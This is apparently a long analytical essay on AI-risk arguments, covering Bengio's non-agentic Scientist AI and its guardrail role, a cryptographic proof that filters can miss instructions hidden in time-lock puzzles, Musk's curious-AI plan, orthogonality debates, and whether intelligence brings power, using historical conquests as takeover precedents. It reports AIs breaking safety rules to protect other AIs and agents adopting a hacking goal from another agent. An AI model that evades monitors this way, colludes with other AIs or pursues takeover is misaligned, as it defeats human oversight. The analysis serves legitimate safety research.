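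Under their definition of goal-directedness, a chess program has a goal because it favours winning over losing. A classifier trained with the logarithmic score has none, because the score rewards it only for matching what happens. But a developer who doubles the weight on one answer gives the classifier a preference. Suppose rain falls on 30% of days and the score counts double on rainy ones. The classifier then earns its best average score by reporting the probability of rain q that maximizes 2 × 0.3 × log q + 0.7 × log(1 − q), which is q = 0.6/1.3, or about 46%. It now overstates the chance of rain, although nobody gave it an explicit goal.

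Bengio and colleagues say that a language model that has only learned to predict human text has no goals in this sense either. It can still serve as part of an agent, because a user can write a goal into the prompt and the model will continue the text as a person with that goal might. Levine reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, and that the goal came from another AI agent rather than a human. Further training to please users or earn rewards also usually adds goals.

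Unlike a chatbot, the Scientist AI would use a world model to generate theories of cause and effect that might explain the data. It would give more weight to theories that are short and make the data likely. An "inference machine" would then calculate the probability of a given answer to a question under some background conditions, averaging over the theories according to their weights.

For example, suppose two theories about a new drug fit the evidence equally well and are equally short. Under one, the drug would damage the liver in 40% of patients, and under the other, in none. The Scientist AI should report a 20% risk. An ordinary neural network can settle on the second theory and report almost no risk, because the usual training methods don't penalize it for ignoring the first.

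The design also distinguishes "someone wrote X" from "X is true". An AI that learns by imitating text learns what people would say, including when they are lying or trying to get their way. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating human drives could explain why some current AIs break safety rules to protect other AIs. The Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data as an event to explain, whose possible causes include the truth of the sentence and the author's motives.

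### Why its designers expect no goals

The designers' main reason is that nothing in training would reward the Scientist AI for its effects on the world. A reinforcement learning system tries actions and repeats those that earn reward. The Scientist AI would instead adjust its internal numbers to fit a fixed set of data, and its answers would never change that data during training.

Each well-posed question should also have a single correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, so a fully trained system could not choose an answer for its effects. The exception is a question that assumes something impossible. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B, so if B has probability zero, the ratio is undefined and no answer can be marked wrong. The designers would therefore reject questions with contradictory conditions. They would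 also give the system no memory between questions, so it could not carry a plan from one to the next.

Their last reason concerns theories that contain a hidden agenda. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its starting weight, so ten bits of "agentic instructions" would reduce that weight by a factor of 1,024. This is weak protection by itself because the penalty doesn't grow with the data. If the theory with the agenda gave each observation a probability 1% higher than a rival theory without it, it would overcome the penalty after about 700 observations. The argument therefore works only if the agenda makes predictions worse. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, because computing power is limited and pursuing the agenda would leave less of it for prediction. They say this threat needs more research.

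### What has happened to the proposal

The plan has attracted money and political interest. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million in philanthropic funding. The Gates Foundation added a grant in August (LawZero, 2025). In February 2026, Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a potential area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

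The theory has advanced further. In July 2026 Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published a formal safety argument. They call a predictor dangerous if using it would make a specified harm too likely, even when a guardrail withholds risky answers. Their theorem then limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

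The definition of R starts with an imagined, huge collection of randomly generated predictors, sorted into bands by how well they score in training. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

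Those figures are illustrative, and the theorem doesn't supply real ones. The argument for a small R is that a difficult harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, which a predictor is unlikely to produce by accident. This is convincing for typical random predictors, but those are useless. The relevant share is the one among the rare predictors that forecast extremely well, and we know much less about them. The argument for a small C is that training contains no signal that favours harmful results.

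The safety argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent built around the predictor. It specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't give a finished algorithm for that step. *AI Safety* treats the Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that would also need independent verification and operational controls.

Testing a finished system for hidden goals would be difficult too. Levine notes that many combinations of a world model and a goal can fit the same behaviour. A predictor that calls a dangerous action safe may be mistaken, or it may be misleading people in pursuit of a goal. Bengio and colleagues look for intention statistically, by checking whether a system reliably produces a result that aimless behaviour would almost never reach. An inspector would learn little from one false reassurance. A hundred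 that all helped the same plan would be alarming, but by then the plan might have worked.

### Does good prediction require steering?

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea of a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts, partly because predicting well can require experiments. In their online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they give the example of an experimenter who may notice halfway through that the apparatus needs stronger magnets and have to change the plan. Even without experiments, an AI has to choose which thoughts to think and in what order, which they also count as steering.

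In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues answered the point about experiments by dividing up the work. The Scientist AI keeps several competing theories. A separate generator proposes experiments, favouring those that would best distinguish between the theories. A guardrail removes the dangerous ones, and people carry out the rest, obtaining any equipment they need, such as stronger magnets. The results go into the data, and the cycle starts again. This approach could work for much of science, but it would be slower than letting an AI run the laboratory.

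The point about choosing thoughts is harder to avoid, and the 2026 version of the design incorporates part of it. It includes an "Explainer" that picks out intermediate claims worth considering, as a mathematician might sketch a proof before judging whether a conjecture is true. The target of this search is a more accurate answer, and a system can search for that without preferring any state of the outside world. A chess program, for example, searches millions of positions for a good move but doesn't search for ways to control its electricity supply. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument establishes that a good predictor must steer its own computation, but they need a further argument to show that this would develop into steering the world.

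One objection is that a search powerful enough to find good explanations might contain a part with its own goals, which would answer honestly until dishonesty served those goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer in their Scientist AI has to state its reasoning in sentences that the predictor can check, so hidden goals should either show up in the text or make the predictions worse. They admit that this doesn't cover beliefs the system can't put into words. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a successful Scientist AI would fail in the same kinds of ways as an agent.

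A predictor can also influence the world without containing a hidden agent. Imagine a widely trusted AI that publishes the chance that a certain bank will fail. If it publishes 95%, customers withdraw their money and the bank probably fails, but if it publishes 2%, they leave their money there and the bank probably survives. Both forecasts could turn out accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to publish. The 2025 proposal is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. That removes the AI's influence from the question, but the forecast may then be wrong once people read it. In the 2026 version, ordinary code that people can inspect chooses between such forecasts by stated rules. Someone still has to decide what the rules should favour, and the designers would rather people did this openly than the predictor did it unseen.

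### Can intelligence be separated from judgement?

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, approach the question through cryptography. They study filters that try to block harmful requests to a powerful, untrusted AI or harmful answers from it. They conclude that such filters can't make the AI safe without access to its internal workings.

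Their main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One kind requires squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes has a shortcut, but anyone else apparently has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

An attacker can hide a harmful instruction in such a puzzle. Programs that write ordinary prompts make many random choices between words, and the attacker uses those choices to encode the puzzle, so the result looks like an innocent prompt. An AI built for this can recover the choices, solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the AI doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

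Two further theorems cover filters with more computing time, but in these the AI works with the attacker, by sharing a secret key or using a public one. A fourth theorem covers filters that check the AI's answers. For any language model, there is a second model that takes about as long to run, and a standard of harm by which the second model's answers are harmful, yet no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

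These theorems show that some AIs defeat outside filters, but not that every AI does. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography that once seemed artificial have led to real thefts, including one of more than $60 million in 2016. The theorems also don't cover a filter that can examine the AI's internal workings.

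The paper's title can be read more broadly than the mathematics supports. "Judgement" here means the ability to tell harmful requests and answers from harmless ones. The theorems do not imply that a system that understands the world must want something, so they do not challenge the Humean claim. They do count against using a Scientist AI as a guardrail, as Ball and colleagues say directly. A guardrail weaker than the agent it checks can miss hidden instructions. If the guardrail is equally capable, they ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all.

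The 2025 proposal already required a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. One answer to Ball and colleagues' question is that checking a plan is often easier than finding one, and an agent may also have tools and speed that a question-answering system lacks. Their theorem about answers limits this reply, because checking is the hard part in the cases it covers. They add that carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to learn whether it is harmful, and conclude that agency is needed. A guardrail could instead refuse whatever it can't assess, but if the harmful answers look exactly like the safe ones, it would have to refuse both.

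### The pressure to build agents

Even if a goalless AI is possible, developers may not want to build one, as Bengio and colleagues themselves said in 2025. Companies are competing for a prize worth around $10 quadrillion, by one estimate that Bengio and colleagues cite, and governments want military advantages. Both pressures favour AIs that act on their own. Levine reports that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete about half the time has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster recently. It had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026.

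A Scientist AI can also become an agent without any change to the model. A user only has to ask what someone with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. This procedure puts Armstrong's Oracle argument into practice, and Bengio and colleagues list it among the ways people could misuse their design. They propose using another copy of the Scientist AI to block dangerous answers, and say laws and treaties would also be needed. They hope governments will agree more easily to restrict agents if people can get many of the benefits of AI without them.

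LawZero's immediate plan assumes that agents exist. Be Giant reports that LawZero will first use its Scientist AI to monitor systems such as Claude and Gemini and block actions whose estimated risk is too high. LawZero would then have to keep this guardrail as capable as the agents of much richer companies. Those companies would also have to accept the delays and refusals it caused, including refusals of harmless, profitable actions.

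## The view that understanding the universe would make an AI's aims benign

Some people expect an AI's knowledge to protect humanity. Elon Musk thinks that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would keep people around because they are interesting. Some philosophers think that a mind that understood enough would drop a bad goal, such as turning the world into paperclips, because it would see that the goal was not worth pursuing.

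Musk's plan is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because engineers would have to give the AI its curiosity. But the philosophers challenge the thesis. If they are right, an AI could start with almost any goal and reason its way to a better one.

### Musk's curious AI

When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He reasoned that a superintelligence would find humanity more interesting than all the solar system's other planets, moons and asteroids combined (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He preferred making an AI curious to programming morality into it, which would raise the question of whose morality to use.

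Two years later he sounded less sure of the outcome. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports him saying that AI would most likely be good for people, but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't. Musk gave a much fuller version of the argument in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers give the AI the final goal of understanding the universe.
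2. Nobody can understand the universe without existing, being curious and caring about truth. The AI will therefore want intelligence to survive and spread.
3. A curious AI will want to see what becomes of humanity, which is more interesting than rocks.
4. Eliminating people would gain the AI very little, perhaps a few more robots or solar cells, and would destroy everything it could still learn from them.
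5. The AI will therefore keep humanity and help it to grow.

Musk told Patel that these were probabilities, not certainties. In August 2026 he reportedly told staff at Cursor, which SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objects that being first is no help if nobody can control the result. The remark makes more sense alongside the interview, where Musk said that people could still try to give the AI the right values. Whoever built it first would choose those values.

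### Would a curious AI keep people free?

The argument that an AI would give up little by sparing Earth is somewhat persuasive. Earth has only about three millionths of the solar system's mass, and nobody can bring back a civilization once it is gone. An AI that was unsure what it could still learn from people would have a reason not to destroy them.

But on that reasoning, people matter to the AI as a source of information, and it might have better ways to get the information than leaving them alone. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also dissect a few thousand people and run simulations from then on. Even if the AI were interested in human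 flourishing, it could lose interest. Scientists have built colonies of very happy rats, learned what happened and gone back to other experiments.

The AI would compare a free humanity with everything else it could do with the same matter and energy, whereas Musk compares humanity with rocks. Patel raised this in the interview, asking why the AI wouldn't find new kinds of robots more interesting. Musk replied that variety matters as well as numbers, so replacing humanity with a slightly larger number of identical robots would be a poor exchange. Patel noted that the AI could also make a million different kinds of robot.

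In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares test this sort of reasoning with a less appealing value by imagining an AI that loves symmetry. People are roughly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more so. If it needed human beings, it could clone the most symmetrical one. If it needed the people alive today, it could store them using few resources instead of letting them move around freely. People still have no better source of eggs than chickens, yet they keep chickens in factory farms and have bred them to lay faster. Conditions improve only when someone with some power cares about the chickens.

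Musk also seems to think that kind of care is needed. When Patel said that people study the universe without spreading chimpanzees across it, Musk replied that people have at least created reserves for chimpanzees. He added that he would remind Grok, xAI's chatbot, to expand human consciousness. That reminder would give the AI a direct concern for people, which its curiosity was supposed to make unnecessary.

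Patel also mentioned physicists who made real discoveries while working for the Soviet Union or Nazi Germany. Musk replied that they were stuck in systems they couldn't escape. That may excuse some of them, but being right about physics still didn't determine whom their work helped. Musk then said that reality is the best check on an AI, since nobody can fool physics. Patel answered that an AI could get the physics right and still mislead people about what it had done.

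Developers may also struggle to give an AI this goal at all. Alexander imagines developers who reward an AI whenever it acts curious. The AI explores jungles, sends probes to Neptune's moons, and passes every test. But it may have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to get if the solar system were empty. Or it may value complexity, as defined by a mathematical measure on which random noise scores higher than people.

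In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares cite a failure from July 2025, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations while under an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The incident shows that telling an AI to seek the truth can fail to make even its statements truthful. It doesn't show what a superintelligence would want, since Grok was a chatbot following a prompt.

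### Müller and Cannon's two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers' version doesn't depend on anyone installing curiosity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual case for AI risk like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk to humanity.

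They accept both premises but think that "intelligence" changes meaning between them, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given goal.

Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of intelligence throughout doesn't help. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. People have general intelligence, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether that was a good way to spend a life, so a superintelligence should be able to ask this too. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful, because a chess program can beat everyone alive without any information about the world beyond the board. To be dangerous, it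 would have to "widen the frame", for example by taking into account that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who decides which battles matter.

Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved Go program. Writers on AI risk expect it to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it could have the first thought but not the second.

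Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a program that can consider any thought a person can, but accepts only those it finds true. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins. Greater intelligence would make the program less likely to accept that claim, just as it would make it less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

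Häggström applies the same reasoning to an AI that wants paperclips and wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would normally produce fewer, so it keeps its goal. Häggström allows exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI changed its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it did. The first AI would then agree to change, but only because that would leave more paperclips.

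This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary. Facts about power supplies matter to the Go program because they affect its chances of winning, while facts about promises mostly don't affect them. But the answer assumes that the AI has one clear and stable final goal, and Häggström admits that this makes part of his argument circular. An AI with several vague, conflicting drives might revise them on reflection, as people do. The revision wouldn't necessarily be an improvement, since a person who thinks hard about conflicting loyalties can become crueller.

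### The moral realist's case

Müller and Cannon's argument would be much stronger if there were a standard for goals that didn't depend on what anyone wanted. Moral realists believe there is. Their case against the orthogonality thesis needs three claims:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover which ones.
3. An agent that judges that it ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. Philosophers call this moral internalism.

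Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

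The realist's best argument starts with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2023) uses against the thesis. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. He knows all the facts about the pain and makes no mistake about how to get what he wants, yet his preference seems irrational. If it is, final goals can be irrational, not just the means chosen to reach them.

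Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, adds that a superintelligence would have to know a great deal of mathematics. Mathematical facts, like moral facts as he understands them, can't be observed in a laboratory, so a mind able to discover one kind should be able to discover the other. Nobody would expect a superintelligence to deny evolution, even though a human genius might. The essay also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who grants that a paperclip AI might master moral philosophy in order to deceive people without ever applying it to its own goal, but denies that this is obvious. Bentham's Bulldog gives the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance of being true.

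A commenter on the essay replied that a person can reason perfectly and still have crazy values. Reasoning removes contradictions, but the man who ignores Tuesdays need not contradict himself. From most starting points, careful reasoning might lead to a consistent set of false moral beliefs. Bentham's Bulldog answered that reasoning also lets people grasp truths that their earlier beliefs didn't contain. Whether the comparison with mathematics holds depends on who is right. A mathematician who starts from a false claim can often derive a contradiction from it, but it isn't clear that a superintelligence with bad values would ever find a similar sign of error.

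An AI that discovered the moral truth might still not care about it. Dung describes amoralists, people who could write excellent ethics papers and give good advice without feeling any pull to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such people could exist, and deny only that an amoralist who says "I ought to help" is making a genuine moral judgement. By the same reasoning, an AI could say that killing is wrong and go on killing. An internalist would conclude that it hadn't really judged killing to be wrong, but the AI would be just as dangerous.

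Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, distinguishes moral reasoning, which includes working out principles, from the intention to act on them and from the ability to reflect on and revise them. He would credit an AI with an ethics of its own only if it had all three. The realist has to explain why getting better at moral reasoning would also give an AI the intention to act on its principles.

### Goertzel's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

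Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who once directed research at Yudkowsky's institute, accepts that an AI with deep understanding and a narrow, destructive goal could exist, but he sees no good reason to think it likely. He takes this position in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, his 2025 response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

He argues that developers will create "mind children" that begin with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some people. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, but he says nobody will build AI that way. He also thinks intelligence and compassion tend to develop together. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and show more warmth, and people can sympathize with a wider range of creatures than other mammals can. He expects a self-improving AI to become more subtle and adaptable, not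 more single-minded. The outcome would depend on the AI's design, its owners and its early work, and he doesn't guarantee that it would be good.

Goertzel is right that showing that a bad AI is possible doesn't show that it's likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses writers on AI risk of inferring likelihood from possibility. Goertzel's evidence from animals is weaker. Mammals feed their young and many live in groups, which could explain their warmth without intelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things because both served survival and growth. If that is why they are linked, we can't assume the link will hold in machines that developers train in other ways.

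Goertzel is also hopeful because training can change how language models behave. But if developers can train good values into a model, they can presumably train bad ones into it too. Dung notes that reinforcement learning can make a system excellent at pursuing almost any goal its designers reward, including pointless ones. Some game-playing AIs have learned to move in circles forever because it earned them points. Dung leaves open whether the same would be true of an AI that could handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks.

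Part of the view's appeal may be psychological. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe an unspoken assumption that a more intelligent AI would also be safer and more moral. The assumption may be correct, but the feeling that something so clever would know better is not evidence for it.

### The AI could still win

If understanding does improve an AI's aims, the AI may have no reason to fight humanity, but it would be just as likely to win if it fought. Musk told Patel that humans would not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. Müller and Cannon accept that people would lose control of an AI with general superintelligence.

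A perfectly moral AI might not spare people either. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point that if pleasure were the only thing that mattered morally, the AI would have a reason to turn all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested keeping the Milky Way for people and giving up the other galaxies. Bentham's Bulldog goes further and says that if killing everyone really were objectively good, people shouldn't try to prevent it.

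Häggström is sceptical of the three realist claims but thinks they deserve some probability, which should lower estimates of the risk without removing it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a superintelligence will have disastrous goals if understanding does nothing to correct them, and a 25% chance that understanding will correct them. The risk then falls to 22.5%.

Relying on an AI's wisdom could also make a mistake harder to undo. Alexander points out that Musk could order an obedient AI to be curious, then tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. But if he made curiosity the AI's final goal, it would have no reason to obey him.

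## The view that power depends on authority, trust and resources

An AI could have a clear goal and a sound plan and still need people to carry the plan out. Patel, the podcaster who questioned Musk about his curious AI, made this objection in May 2026. If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, he argued, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, physicists have a great deal of it but don't run the world. Patel suspected that extreme power might be even less correlated with this kind of intelligence than with height.

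Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives its president a great deal of authority. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong idea about power because their designers set out to reward strategic reasoning and little else.

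Patel accepts that a machine could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But developers mostly train AIs on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and he doubts that getting better at those tasks brings much power.

Patel also thinks intelligence does more for groups than for the individuals who have it. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and their work helped it build an empire. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly related to how well the country does. That comparison is shaky because rich countries can afford the schools and health care that raise test scores, and researchers dispute the estimates of national IQ, though Trevithick's example doesn't depend on them. Patel concludes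 that automated firms are more likely to outcompete everyone through ordinary capitalism than a single AI is to outthink everyone.

### Power that built up over generations

In *Better without AI*, David Chapman answers comparisons like Bostrom's between humans and other apes by arguing that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that gave people much more power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because culture was changing. The industrial revolution almost certainly didn't come from people being born cleverer. Chapman overlooks how far early humans had already spread, but he is right that the largest gains came without any obvious change in brains.

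Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, uses this view to object to the argument for AI risk. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American of today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from the discoveries of everyone who lived between them, and from banks, the internet and other systems that let huge numbers of people coordinate.

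Grace argues that being cleverer than others in the same society doesn't give a person much better technology than they have. Someone twice as clever as anyone else would earn a larger share of the same goods. Her example is the Manhattan Project, which took about 100,000 people several years, even though the mathematician John von Neumann worked on it. If an AI is only somewhat cleverer than the best scientist, she argues, we shouldn't expect it to produce new weapons that would otherwise take 100,000 people.

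This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by one AI slightly above human level. It applies less well to an AI that has already absorbed what humanity knows. Grace points out that some knowledge exists only in habits or in the layout of factories, so an AI couldn't get all of it by reading. But her best guess is that AIs would be better than people at both absorbing information and coordinating, the two things that made Bob so much more powerful than Alice.

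### What people could withhold

Grace's stronger objection to the usual argument is that Bob's power also depends on what his society lets him do. A person can do more if they are a citizen, have a job or hold office. People could refuse to let AIs own property, vote or sign contracts. If a company owns an AI and sells its work, the company gets the money, and the AI may gain nothing it can use for its own purposes.

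People would also have reason to be wary of hiring such an AI. Grace notes that nobody understands AIs well enough to be sure what they want or how they will behave. An employer might therefore prefer a slightly less capable combination of people and simpler software, particularly for work where betrayal would do a lot of damage. The AI's human competitors will also have AI tools. An AI that can do sums in its head has a real advantage over someone with a calculator when both are comparing prices in a shop, but hardly any when both are choosing a mortgage.

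In some areas there may be little left to gain. Grace guesses that forks are already about 95% as good as they can be, so even a brilliant designer couldn't make one twice as good. In contests, when one side improves, the other often does too. She imagines incredible AI prosecutors facing incredible AI defence lawyers, with the same verdicts as before. She suspects that many tasks leave a lot of room to improve on human performance, but says this is an open question.

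These barriers work only while people maintain them. A company that refuses to give its AI access to the bank account will move more slowly than a competitor that allows it. An AI might also gain access nobody gave it, by stealing a password or persuading an employee to act for it. Grace's argument therefore shows that an AI's position in society matters, but not that this position will stay weak.

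Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue more broadly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI's effects will be delayed. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast AI improves. For example, a hospital might buy an excellent diagnostic program years before anyone changes the rules on who can prescribe a drug. The three authors take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that superintelligence would follow. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their argument is most convincing for AIs that have to work through existing organizations. A new firm with hardly any human staff would have fewer old procedures to change, although it would still need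 customers and permission to operate.

### Do the cleverest people reach the top?

Patel's claim about physicists and presidents is partly testable. Some of the best evidence comes from Sweden, where the military used to test nearly every man at about age 18. The tests covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed the men and rated qualities such as emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. Researchers could later match the results to the men's careers.

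In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer compared chief executives with the whole male population, using data on 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The figures below are for the median chief executive of a large company, one with at least 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion) in assets.

| Measure | Share of the population he exceeded |
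|---|---|
| Height | 74% |
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Psychologists' rating | 92% |
| All three combined | 95% |
| Pay | 99.9% |

The typical head of a large company was cleverer than about five men in six. Doctors, lawyers and engineers scored slightly higher on average. The psychologists' rating was the best predictor of who would become a chief executive, with nearly twice the weight of cognitive ability. An extra centimetre of height helped a man's chances about as much as an extra 0.9 IQ points.

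The three traits together accounted for only about 9% of the variation in chief executives' pay, while the size of the company accounted for 39%. For every man running a large company, more than 100 men in lower management had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive. Adams and colleagues concluded that the traits seem necessary for reaching the top but are not sufficient. They suggested that experience, connections and luck may explain some of the rest.

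Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues used the same military tests to study Swedish politicians in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017). Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on cognitive ability, and members of parliament scored 0.84 above, which on a bell curve is better than about 80% of people. Average scores rose at every step, from unsuccessful candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Most of the gap remained when the researchers compared elected politicians with their brothers, so family background can't explain all of it.

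These data include academics similar to Patel's physicists. Academic economists and political scientists had the highest cognitive scores, after doctors, of the professions that Dal Bó and colleagues compared, but some of the lowest ratings for leadership.

Researchers disagree about whether cognitive ability keeps rising with pay among the highest earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men. Ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above average. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The economist Marko Terviö looked for the same pattern in Finland, which also tested its conscripts, but found in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) that the link between ability and earnings became steeper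 near the top. The average Finnish man in the top 1% of earners scored at about the 80th percentile for cognitive ability. Terviö couldn't explain why the Swedish results differed.

He and two colleagues then compared more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, and found a similar steepening in both countries. Cowen (2024) reports in *IQ matters more at the very top* that the top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings. Some men with high scores earned very little, but almost none of the men with the lowest scores were top earners. Sweden's plateau may therefore be an exception. In all three countries, the top earners scored well above average but were not mainly the cleverest men.

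These results support a moderate version of Patel's claim. Intelligence helps people get powerful or well-paid jobs, and very few get them without a fair amount of it, but it doesn't explain most of the differences in success.

### What a weak correlation can show

The correlation between ability and success among people depends on how much their ability differs, so it can be weak even if a much larger difference in ability would be decisive. Suppose the winner of a contest is whoever has the higher total of ability and everything else, such as money, allies and luck. Suppose everything else varies three times as much from person to person as ability does. Ability then accounts for 1/(1 + 3²), or 10%, of the variation in people's totals, close to the 9% that Adams and colleagues found for pay.

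If one contestant is one standard deviation more able than the other, and we know nothing else about them, the more able one wins about 59% of the time. If the gap is ten standard deviations, the more able one wins about 99% of the time, even though ability matters exactly as much as before.

This calculation assumes that enough ability can make up for a lack of anything else. If power is more like ability multiplied by authority, then even a very clever AI would have no power without authority. We can't use data on Swedish men to decide which model is right for AI, because nearly all of those men could open a bank account, apply for a job and vote. They also competed under laws that stop clever people from taking whatever they can.

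People who expect AI to win often dismiss the human evidence because they think all humans are nearly the same, but Grace thinks this is a mistake for at least some skills. In chess, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s and world champion level in 1997, so they took about 40 years to cross the human range. Human differences can therefore be large on the scale of a particular skill, but we can't infer from this how far above people an AI could go, or what it could do with the lead.

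### The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

The conquests of Mexico and Peru are a better test of whether a group with little local authority can take over a large society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even if it starts with few resources, knows little about the place and has only a modest lead in technology and cunning.

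Knowledge did help the Spaniards. Cortés had two interpreters: a shipwrecked Spaniard who spoke Maya, and Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke Maya and Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. He learned through them which peoples resented Aztec rule. Pizarro could draw on Cortés's success in seizing a ruler, which Atahualpa had probably never heard about.

The Aztecs also understood a good deal about the threat they faced, but they had no steel or horses. The historian Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), rejects the story that they took Cortés for a god. She argues that they soon recognized the danger and lost mainly because the Spaniards had better technology.

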